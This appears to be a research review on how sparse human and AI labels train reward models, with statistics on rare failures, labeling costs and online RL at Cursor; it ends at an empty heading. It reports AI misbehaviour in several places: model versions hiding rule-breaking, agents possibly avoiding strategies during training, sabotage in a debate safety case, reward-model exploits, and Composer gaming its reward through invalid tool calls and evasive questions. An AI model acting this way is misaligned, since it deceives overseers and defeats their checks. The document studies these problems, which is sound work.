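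A score contains little information. When the expert scored the same story repeatedly, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the stories' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and everything is normally distributed, one score carries about 1.3 bits of information, while a comparison carries at most one. A critique can include the reasons for a low score, such as an ending that contradicts the opening or dialogue full of clichés. A reward model given only a score of 55 has to infer the reason from many other stories, and may learn to penalize something that merely tends to accompany bad endings.

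The scores turned out to be unnecessary. In another version, the reward model saw the expert's written feedback while assessing a story, and the researchers then trained it to produce similar assessments without the feedback. With the ultra-light number of labels, this closed about 80% of the gap, whether or not the feedback included a score.

The content of the critiques may not explain the whole difference, because the reward model trained on bare scores also output its number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first. Writing an assessment may itself make a reward model harder to exploit, and Ye and Benton did not test a model that wrote assessments but learned only from scores.

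Evidence from human annotators suggests the same, though the effect is smaller. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to predict an individual annotator's choices, each with three possible answers, from examples of that person's earlier judgments. Adding the annotator's spoken explanations raised accuracy from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness and from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness. Doubling the examples from four to eight added at most 0.3 percentage points.

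The explanations took roughly five times as long to collect as the judgments. For quick comparisons, a developer could collect about six labels without explanations in the time it takes to collect one with an explanation. Explanations add proportionally less time when judgments are slow. An expert who has spent an hour on a research plan has already worked out what is wrong with it, and ten minutes of writing would add only 17% to the time. The experts in *GDPval* wrote detailed justifications for their choices anyway.

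### Measuring agreement with the expert

To choose between rubrics and follow the reward model's condition during training, Ye and Benton measured how well its scores agreed with the expert's. They used advantages instead of raw scores. A response's advantage is its score minus the average for all responses to the same prompt. The agreement measure is

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[A_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}} \mid x\right]}{\sigma\left[A_{\text{exp}} \mid x\right]\,\sigma\left[A_{\text{pr}} \mid x\right]}\right]$$

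where A_exp and A_pr are the advantages according to the expert and the reward model, σ is a standard deviation, and the outer average runs over prompts. A value of 1 means perfect agreement up to scale, and 0 means none. Suppose the policy writes four stories for one prompt:

| Story | Expert score | Expert advantage | Reward model score | Reward model advantage | Product of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
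| A | 60 | −5 | 70 | −5 | 25 |
| B | 70 | 5 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | −15 | 72 | −3 | 45 |
| D | 80 | 15 | 83 | 8 | 120 |

The average product is 47.5, and the standard deviations are 11.2 and 4.9, so the correlation for this prompt is 0.86. The reward model scores every story too high, but this does no harm because only differences within the group affect training. If the correlation on a second prompt were 0.14, the average over the two would be 0.50.

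In theory, training should improve the responses to a prompt when the reward model's advantages for them correlate positively with the expert's. Suppose one small update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage under the reward model. The expected change in the expert's score is then proportional to the average product of the two advantages.

The prediction was too optimistic. It was nearly always for an improvement, even when the expert's score was falling. At about update 560 of one run, it was correctly for a decline, but the actual drop was much larger than predicted. The researchers suspect that failures such as incoherence, invented facts and excessive length can start suddenly, which a calculation based on one small step cannot capture. The correlation was more useful for choosing between reward models built in the same way and for noticing when agreement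 was falling quickly.

Ye and Benton found that it also takes around 1,000 expert scores to measure clearly. In a rough calculation with 16 responses per prompt and a true correlation of 0.4, the estimate for one prompt has a standard error of about 0.22. Averaging over six prompts, or about 100 scores, reduces this to 0.09, nearly as large as the differences of about 0.1 between rubrics. With 50 prompts and 800 scores, it is 0.03, not counting real variation between prompts.

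At an hour per judgment, 1,000 scores would take one expert about half a year of full-time work. Comparing the expert's average score before and after some training, as in the 100-label checks, takes much less time and directly measures whether quality has fallen.

### Choosing responses for the expert to read

Ye and Benton tried two alternatives to picking responses at random for the rubrics and examples. One favored responses whose ten scores from the same reward model varied most relative to their average. The other favored responses where the reward model's advantage differed most from the expert's. Neither improved agreement with the expert, at the start or after the policy had changed. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same responses than between the averages for the selection methods.

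The second method could not have saved expert time, because the expert has to score every candidate before anyone can find the largest disagreements. It can only help choose which critiques to include in a prompt. The test also covered only reward models that learn from a handful of examples in their prompts, drawn from a pool of about 100 responses. Selection might matter more when fine-tuning on thousands of critiques.

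Chen and colleagues saw a small benefit from selecting prompts and responses for diversity. Scores on two versions of a knowledge benchmark were 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than with random selection of the current policy's outputs.

### Replacing the stand-in with people

Human experts would be harder to learn from than a single Claude model. Experts in *GDPval* agreed on 71% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on critiques from several people would have to reconcile different standards. People also get tired. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, one reviewer who worked without AI findings spent a median of 4.4 minutes per ad on the first 20 ads and 1.5 minutes on the last 20, and the share of scenes they marked as faulty fell from 25% to 12%.

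The same Claude model provided the labels and measured the results. If a policy learned to write stories that the model rated highly but human readers would dislike, it would still score well on performance gap recovered. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and two sets of models, with one or two runs per method, and runs with identical data but different random seeds varied considerably. The difference between fine-tuning and rubrics is too large for that variation to explain, but the exact savings may not hold across seeds.

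Even a twentyfold reduction in labels leaves a lot of human work. Direct training on stories used about 150,000 labels, so the ultra-light setting needed around 7,500. At an hour per critique, one person would need nearly four years of full-time work. Fifty experts could do it in about four weeks, but every refresh of 1,500 critiques would take each expert 30 hours.

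## What sparse labels miss when failures are rare

The experiments with stand-in experts measured success by the average score, and rare failures hardly change an average. If one story in 100,000 scores 0 instead of 80, the average falls by 0.0008 points. A ratio of policy samples to labels that keeps average quality high can therefore leave overseers without any examples of serious failures.

### How many failures the labels include

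Suppose a run has N policy samples, overseers label one random sample in every ρ, and a fraction f of all samples are failures. The run then contains about Nf failures, and each has a 1/ρ chance of receiving a label:

$$\text{expected labeled failures} = \frac{Nf}{\rho}, \qquad P(\text{none}) \approx e^{-Nf/\rho}$$

OpenAI's 2019 summarization runs had 2 million samples and 60,000 labels, so ρ was about 33. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 samples would turn up about 20 times in such a run. If the labels covered random samples, overseers would label 0.6 of these failures on average and would have a 55% chance of labeling none. They would need 300,000 labels for a 95% chance of labeling at least one.

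Workers chose among four responses for each of those labels, so they would have seen 2.4 such failures on average. But the data would not show whether a rejected summary was dangerous or just dull.

Clean labels give only a weak guarantee. If overseers label n random samples and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because at that rate all n labels would be clean with probability e⁻³, or 5%. After 60,000 clean labels, the failure rate could still be one in 20,000, or 100 failures in a run of 2 million samples. After 1,000 clean expert judgments, the rate could be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in 1 million samples.

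Real models do fail at such low rates. Anthropic's April 2026 *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model broke rules they appeared to recognize and hid that they had done so.

AI graders can check far more responses than people can, but the size of their sample still limits how rare a failure they can detect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI and set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003%. Ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 responses labeled free of that misbehavior. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

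### When single mistakes cost little

Missing a rare failure matters less if each failure does little harm and training eventually corrects it. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so only average behavior over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new data corrects it before it does much harm.

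Let D be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of

$$D\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

The average shortfall per decision is then proportional to Dk/√T, so it shrinks as the number of decisions, T, grows. Leaving out the constant, if a decision can cost at most $1 (D) and the delay, k, is 1,000, the limit on the average is $1 after 1 million decisions and 10 cents after 100 million. A delay ten times as long requires a hundred times as many decisions to reach the same limit.

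This argument assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute one, partly because some effects take years to appear. With sparse labels, a reward model supplies the measure for most decisions, so retraining repeats that model's errors until labels contradict them.

The system must also learn quickly from new labels. If overseers label one decision in ρ, an average of ρ failures occur before they label one, however rare the failure is. If ρ is 33 and the reward model needs 20 labeled examples to learn to penalize the failure, about 670 failures occur first. At one failure in 100,000 samples, this takes 67 million samples. For a system used that much, the harm is small if each failure wastes an hour of someone's time, but not if each one deletes a company's records.

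Mathematicians have proved the √T guarantee for convex losses, which have no poor local minima where training can get stuck. Neural network losses are not convex. Christiano expects a similar result anyway, as long as training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one, but his argument is informal.

Christiano warns that even if retraining corrects every AI system before it can corrupt the training process or seize resources, a situation could still deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps that people don't understand. Overseers would label those steps as harmless, and further training would reinforce them.

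### Random checks on a running system

Christiano had earlier proposed a way to keep supplying labels after deployment. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, an autonomous system flips a biased coin whenever it needs human judgment, and a person reviews the decision only if the coin comes up heads, which happens 0.001% of the time in his example. The system always acts on its prediction of what the person would say, and any review may come long after the decision.

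This is one label per 100,000 decisions. If one decision in 100,000 is a failure, people would review one failure per 10 billion decisions on average. Christiano responds that a capable predictor can use other information. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object if they were dropped, without having seen it happen. He expects weaker systems to need more frequent reviews, which many similar machines could share.

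His post *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the decisions to be reviewed should be chosen at random, after the system has made them. If the system cannot predict which decisions people will review, the reviewed and unreviewed ones cannot differ noticeably, so good behavior on the first group carries over to the second. If people reviewed only decisions made during office hours, the system could learn to behave well only at those times. Even with unpredictable reviews, the 3/n limit still applies, because a few rare failures make no noticeable difference between the two groups.

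### Continued training in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use the low-stakes argument in such a case for the UK AI Security Institute. They imagine an AI company running a research agent in a datacenter with no outside connection. The agent works on a question for perhaps 12 hours and returns a paper, and the datacenter then resets. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as false results.

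The agent learns through debates about whether its answers are right. The case rests on four claims:

- The agent has become good at debating.
- An agent that debates well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

To support the third claim, the developer uses debate to assess every answer and action, and retrains the models every k steps. People could not judge so many debates, so a model simulates human judges. The developer needs human labels to build and check this model. The case requires that people make few systematic errors and that the model closely matches their judgments, including on new debates during deployment.

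Buhl and colleagues do not specify how many human judgments to collect. By the 3/n rule, showing that the simulated judge errs less than 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 random checks without an error. If each check took 11 minutes, the average time for a debate in one earlier study, this would require about 550 hours of human work. The developer would have to repeat the checks whenever the agent or its tasks changed substantially.

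The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or ten errors on average. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions and errors are independent, about one run in 4 million reaches that number. At an error rate of 0.3%, about half of all runs do. The safety case cautiously assumes that every error does as much harm as possible. Resetting the datacenter is meant to prevent errors from adding up across runs. The company also uses a paper only if it passes several separate debates.

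If a few errors can cause great harm, retraining comes too late, and the third and fourth claims fail. The agent might also avoid certain strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them, and no one yet knows how to rule this out reliably. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for paying too little attention to a system's whole life cycle. The debate sketch covers deployment, but it would need human judgments for as long as the agent keeps changing.

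### Labeling where failures are likely

Overseers can find more failures by using an automatic filter to help choose which samples to label. Suppose a filter flags 1% of 2 million samples, and these contain 18 of the 20 failures. With 60,000 labels, overseers can label all 20,000 flagged samples and spread the other 40,000 labels randomly over the rest. This gives them at least 18 failures to train on, compared with an expected 0.6 if they chose all 60,000 samples at random. But even if the 40,000 randomly chosen samples contain no failures, by the 3/n rule there could still be up to about 150 among the unflagged samples.

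When a single mistake is irreparable, overseers have to step in before the system acts. A system that avoids catastrophe with 99.999% probability at each decision has less than a 0.01% chance of making 1 million decisions without one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, a system that doesn't keep asking a mentor for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

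*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that a system can ask its mentor for help less and less often and still become almost as safe as the mentor, if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The system acts alone when a situation resembles ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help.

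### Results from searching for failures

Anthropic's workers already sought out harmful responses in 2022, and later methods automate the search.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods find failures as they really occur. They sampled 1 billion short responses from a small Qwen model and searched for behaviors, such as profanity or unexpected Chinese characters, that occur in about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 responses. Finding a behavior with frequency p by random sampling takes 1/p responses on average. For example, when asked what "get sandbagged" means, the model swore in about 1 of every 18,000 responses.

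No method produced faithful examples with few model calls. Prompting the model to show a behavior produced examples quickly, but they differed greatly from the natural ones, and using more than about 100,000 model calls hardly helped. Fine-tuning on natural examples caught up after about 1 million calls, but those examples had to be found first. In the sandbagging case, most natural failures were ordinary explanations containing a swear word, while a prompted one was a string of insults and nonsense. A reward model trained on labels for the prompted responses might learn to penalize nonsense and still miss the natural failures.

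Deliberately chosen cases are also poor evidence of how often failures occur. Williams and colleagues compared prompts that had caused failures before with a random sample of past conversations, for which a new model wrote the next response. For types of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts that had caused failures.

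Random samples can also mislead if the test differs from real use. The same team predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, and the prediction was too low mainly because the test environment did not match the real one.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for errors in the reward model itself. They start with a policy that usually writes good responses. At each step, they favor those of its most likely next words that lower the reward model's score, which produces good responses with low scores. They reverse the process to produce bad responses with high scores. Adding corrected pairs based on 5% of the training data made the reward model less sensitive, on average, to padding, repetition and misspellings without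 reducing its ordinary accuracy. They used no new human labels, so the method relies on the starting policies to produce responses that really are good or bad.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models succeeded. One reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. If an expert labeled 1,000 such responses, roughly 800 or more would be real errors, whereas if failures occur once in 100,000 responses, a random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.01 failures on average.

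Adding about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with a better ordinary response, let the policy train two to three times as long before it became worse than its starting point. The added pairs raised peak quality only slightly, and adding more made results worse, probably because the examples were too similar. After two rounds the search found no more errors, but it cannot find errors that both reward models share. The whole procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

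### Forecasting failures beyond the test set

A developer can learn more from a test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure, instead of recording only whether it did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest test queries to predict how risky the riskiest queries will be in a much larger deployment. In the paper's model, the negative logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

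Suppose the riskiest query in 100 causes a failure with probability 0.0001, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 0.001. The negative natural logarithm of the probability falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times as large. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should cause a failure about 2% of the time. Overseers could then concentrate on the most dangerous kinds of queries before deployment.

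When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of dangerous misuse among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across several sample sizes, 34% of forecasts were too low. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so it cannot forecast failures caused by kinds of queries missing from the test.

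## What labels cost and what can replace them

At 2026 prices, the 300,000 random labels needed for a 95% chance of catching a one-in-100,000 failure would cost at least $300,000 from ordinary annotators and $30 million from specialists who charge $100 per judgment. An AI judge could supply them for under $3,000. The real saving depends on the kinds of mistakes the AI judge makes.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

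*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares what the same money buys in human and AI labels and itemizes the cost of each step. The table combines its figures with figures from *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expert comparison of professional work | $86 | 2025, reviewing time at median wages |
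| Human preference label | $1 to over $10 | 2026, textbook estimate |
| Crowdworker comparison | about $1.30 | 2022 labor costs |
| AI preference label | under $0.01 | 2026, textbook estimate |
| AI label decided by 32 votes | $0.010–0.019 | 2026, token prices |
| Two short responses from an 8-billion-parameter model | about $0.0001 | 2026, token prices |

The expert price is probably too low. Reviewers for *GDPval* took an average of 109 minutes the first time they judged a task, and *GDPval* priced that time at the median wage for each occupation. But its reviewers were unusually experienced and would charge more than the median, so a round figure of $100 per expert judgment is cautious.

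Judging made up about 99% of the cost of the AI labels in *Human or Synthetic?*, because a 32-billion-parameter model judged each pair 32 times, and the majority vote decided the label. Each vote cost $0.0003 to $0.0006.

Short policy samples are cheap. At the July 2026 rates that Banerjee and colleagues used, generating 1,000 tokens costs $0.00008 with an 8-billion-parameter model and $0.0006 with a 32-billion-parameter one. These rates exclude scoring each response and updating the policy, which reinforcement learning also requires. An agent that writes a million tokens during a long task would cost about $0.59 in output alone with the 32-billion-parameter model.

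Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that developers already spend more on human data than on computing. They cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Their definition of human data also includes tasks and answers that experts write, so preference comparisons account for only part of the spending.

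### A simple cost model

The cost of a training project is roughly

$$C = pL + sN + Fk$$

where p is the price of a label, L the number of labels, s the price of a policy sample, N the number of samples, F the fixed cost of a round and k the number of rounds. The fixed cost covers engineers' time, retraining the reward model and testing the new policy.

The examples below assume 1 million samples at $0.01 each, which allows for scoring and policy updates, and four rounds at $50,000 each.

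| Labels | Cost of labels | Cost of samples | Cost of rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 expert judgments at $100 | $10,000,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $10,210,000 |
| 10,000 expert judgments at $100 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $1,210,000 |
| 100,000 ordinary comparisons at $1 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $310,000 |
| 100,000 AI labels at $0.01 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $211,000 |

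Cutting the number of labels by 90% lowers the total cost by 88% for expert judgments, 29% for ordinary comparisons, and less than 1% for AI labels. In Ye and Benton's story experiment, written critiques reduced the number of labels needed, which would save about $14 million at $100 per judgment. At that price, a $500,000 vendor contract, Lambert's example of a smaller one, would buy 5,000 expert judgments.

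Total spending on labels exceeds spending on samples until the amortization ratio (samples per label) passes p/s, the price of a label divided by the price of a sample. If an expert judgment costs $100 and a sample costs $0.01, that threshold is 10,000 samples per label, far above 400, the highest ratio among the published pipelines. If an AI label costs $0.01, the threshold is one sample per label.

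### Another round, more labels or more training

An extra round with a fixed cost of $50,000 breaks even if it saves 500 expert judgments, 50,000 ordinary comparisons or 5 million AI labels.

A round can also justify its cost by improving the policy. If every round's reward model is as good as the first, Gao and colleagues' formula for several rounds, with β = 0.5 and a total distance of 2.72, predicts that a second round adds 0.94 standard deviations of quality. For a team that would pay $150,000 for one standard deviation, that gain is worth $141,000. The third round is worth $83,000, the fourth $59,000 and the fifth $46,000. The team should stop after four because the fifth would cost more than it is worth.

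These figures leave out the price of fresh labels. If each extra round needs 1,000 new expert judgments, it costs $150,000, and even the second round is not worth buying. The team could instead divide the labels it was already going to buy. Two rounds then add

$$d\,(\beta \log 2 - \Delta\alpha)$$

standard deviations, where d is the total distance and Δα is how much the smaller label sets lower α, the initial rate of improvement. If α falls by 0.2, the second round is worth $60,000, slightly more than its fixed cost. If α falls by 0.3, it is worth only $19,000. Wolf and colleagues' gains mostly leveled off after three rounds, so the value of later rounds may fall faster than the formula predicts.

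Until true quality peaks, money is usually better spent on more policy training than on more labels. Doubling the run from 1 million to 2 million samples costs $10,000, the same as 100 expert judgments. After the peak, more training makes the policy worse, so only more labels or new rounds can help.

Labels can still be too expensive at that point. In Aouad and colleagues' selection model, going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises the limit on improvement by at most 0.15 standard deviations, which is worth $23,000 to this team. The extra labels would cost $1 million from experts, $10,000 from ordinary annotators and $100 from an AI judge. Only the annotator and AI labels are worth buying, provided they measure the same thing as the expert labels.

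In long agent tasks, generating a sample can cost much more than judging it. If a sample costs $1 and an AI judgment costs $0.01, judging every sample adds only 1% to the cost of sampling, so a developer has little financial reason to train a reward model to reduce the number of judgments.

### Labels from principles and rubrics

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, the best-known way of producing AI labels, in 2022. People write a list of principles, such as that an answer should be truthful and not encourage violence. An AI model then reads a prompt, a pair of responses and one or more of the principles, and picks the response that fits the principles better. Early versions compared the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next word. Newer ones usually have the model write out its reasoning before it chooses. Developers then train a reward model on these labels in the same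 way as on human labels.

Rubrics make the instructions specific to each prompt. Lambert reproduces a template for science questions in which a model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. Essential criteria can have a weight of up to 5, and common mistakes have a weight of −1 or −2. Another model then checks each response against the list. If a response meets criteria worth 5 and 3, misses one worth 1 and makes a mistake worth −2, adding the weights gives 6 out of a possible 9.

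Human judgments can also guide the AI judge directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving AI models nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labeled examples. Because the guidelines can be reused, the human work costs the same for a thousand labels as for a million.

### AI labels compared with human labels

Banerjee and colleagues spent equal amounts on human and AI preference data and used each to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred responses, then trained them on the comparisons with DPO. An AI judge compared the models' outputs with reference answers.

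Most of the improvement from AI-labeled data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. The same spending on human data hardly improved most models, because $1,000 bought only 769 human labels for the helpfulness task, compared with roughly 98,000 AI labels. With $13,000 of human labels from the best source, two of the three models overtook their best AI-labeled versions on helpfulness, but none did on summarization. Training on only 230 human-labeled summaries lowered one model's win rate from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 to recover.

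The experiment does not isolate the value of the labels, because the human-labeled and AI-labeled data contained different responses. The human-labeled summaries came from a dataset published in 2020, while a much newer model wrote the AI-labeled ones. Models that imitate the preferred responses would benefit from better-written responses even if the labels were equally accurate.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *RLTHF* by keeping the response pairs fixed and changing only the labels. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred a policy trained with DPO to its starting model.

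| Source of labels | Assistant conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after automatic correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The original human labels were barely better than GPT-4o's but cost perhaps a hundred times as much. To correct them, the researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed the 25% of conversation labels and 20% of summary labels that conflicted with its predictions. For conversations, this correction made more difference than using human labels instead of GPT-4o's.

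On many tasks, AI judges also agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports this for text classification, and the AI models agreed with the study's human coders more than crowdworkers did. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a GPT-4o judge answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 522 summaries. On almost all measures, it matched an expert auditor better than a majority of human annotators did, and it was about 15 times as fast.

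Professional work is harder to judge as a whole than one criterion at a time. The automatic grader for *GDPval* agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 71%. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, an AI grader agreed with experts on 96.2% of pass-or-fail criteria, and experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. But errors add up over a long rubric. If a grader is wrong on 3.8% of criteria and its errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake on 54% of responses when the rubric has 20 criteria.

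### Errors that more labels do not remove

Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI preference data as the reverse. Noise is error that varies from label to label, while bias pushes every label in the same direction. The average squared error after n labels is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where b is the bias and σ the noise in a single label. More labels shrink only the second term.

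Suppose a developer wants to know how much a confident tone adds to an answer's quality. Human labels have a noise of 1 and no bias, while an AI judge's labels have a noise of 0.3 but overrate confident answers by 0.1. With ten labels each, the typical error is 0.14 for the AI judge and 0.32 for humans. With 100 labels each, the two are about equal. The AI judge's bias keeps its error at about 0.1 even with a million labels, whereas 10,000 human labels reduce the error to 0.01.

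Asking the same judge again has the same limitation. If 11 people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 92% of the time. An AI judge that gets the same 20% of questions wrong every time is right 80% of the time, however many votes it casts. Individual votes by the judge in *Human or Synthetic?* matched its majority vote 92% of the time on helpfulness, which shows that its answers were stable but not that they were correct.

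Agreement rates cannot reveal this problem, because random errors and a consistent preference for confident answers lower them equally, but reinforcement learning amplifies the consistent preference. Many AI judges also prefer text written by their own model, which is a risk when the policy and the judge belong to the same model family. Human labelers are biased too, for example toward flattery and long answers, so the zero in the example understates human bias.

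Once AI labels are cheap, the accuracy of the judge limits training more than the number of labels does. The AI-labeled data in *Human or Synthetic?* fits this pattern. Its benefit leveled off well before the budget reached $1,000, and one model's win rate fell from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to that amount. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that additional pairs helped less and less because a single model wrote all the responses and a single model judged them.

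Using a few human labels to generate more labels also has limits. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes using 500 human labels to train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, then using the classifier to label other pairs. The resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on 1,000 to 2,500 human labels. This saves a useful number of human labels, but far fewer than the classifier generated.

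### Sending only some items to people

A developer can have an AI judge label every item and pay people to check the ones it probably got wrong. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), Shuohang Wang and colleagues had people relabel only the items on which GPT-3 was least confident, which cut labeling costs by 50% to 96% in 2021.

A judge with a consistent bias may be confident when it is wrong, so Xu and colleagues look for suspicious labels in another way:

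1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on these labels.
2. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Labels at the top are probably right.
3. At the very bottom are labels that the reward model rejects even though it trained on them. The method reverses these without asking anyone.
4. People label the pairs just above those.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The process then starts again from step 2.

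People labeled 6% of the pairs for assistant conversations and 7% for summaries. Accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for conversations and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. Having people label about as many randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy by only one or two points. Policies trained on the routed labels did slightly better than those trained entirely on the corrected human labels, with win rates of 58.1% and 62.3%.

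Choosing the right pairs was not enough by itself. In a version of the conversation experiment that started from a weaker AI judge, accuracy reached 87.7% after five cycles. Without the repetition and the filtering of doubtful AI labels, it reached only 75.8%, barely above the initial 75.0%, because the few human labels could not outweigh the many wrong AI labels that remained.

These accuracy figures are probably too high for a real project. The researchers collected no new labels for the experiment and took the "human" answers from the corrected datasets, in which a reward model trained on every original label had already reversed a fifth or a quarter of those labels. That correction removed many of the disagreements that are hard for a reward model to learn, and the 6% does not include the labels used to make it. For comparison, Bai and colleagues' reward model agreed with real workers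 on 67% to 74% of comparisons.

Having experts label all 161,000 conversation pairs at $100 each would cost $16.1 million. If routing worked as well with real experts, sending 6% of the pairs to them and the rest to an AI judge would cut the cost to about $970,000.

How a developer divides a labeling budget matters too. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human labels and the rest on AI labels, without choosing which items people should label. These mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns how to divide a budget between correct answers from people and their preferences among AI outputs. Its guarantees apply to statistical estimates and do not cover training a policy.

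People who check AI labels should not see the AI judge's answer first. Research reviewed in *Double Triangle Annotation* found that showing annotators the answer made them more confident and more likely to agree with it, but no faster. In the paper's own design, reviewers see two conflicting AI answers, so they can't simply accept a suggestion.

### Users as a source of labels

Users judge outputs for free whenever they accept, change or ignore them. Meta's CharacterFlywheel team kept these reactions out of reinforcement learning because it expected the policy to exploit them, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on them directly.

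Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the 2025 version with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

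The policy therefore learns to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

Every suggestion a user sees receives a reaction, so the amortization ratio for these samples is about one, and no reward model is needed to predict the user's reaction. Deploying a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which leaves little time for policy drift.

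The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing them fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

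Fresh labels did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples never earned a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team changed the reward.

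Both failures came from how Cursor converted user behavior into a score. A ratio of one removes the reward model's prediction errors, but the recorded behavior can still differ from what the developer wants. User reactions are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch, and the product must have enough users to supply a batch every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents work for hours without supervision, though each reaction would then cover a finished result.

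### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o rollback

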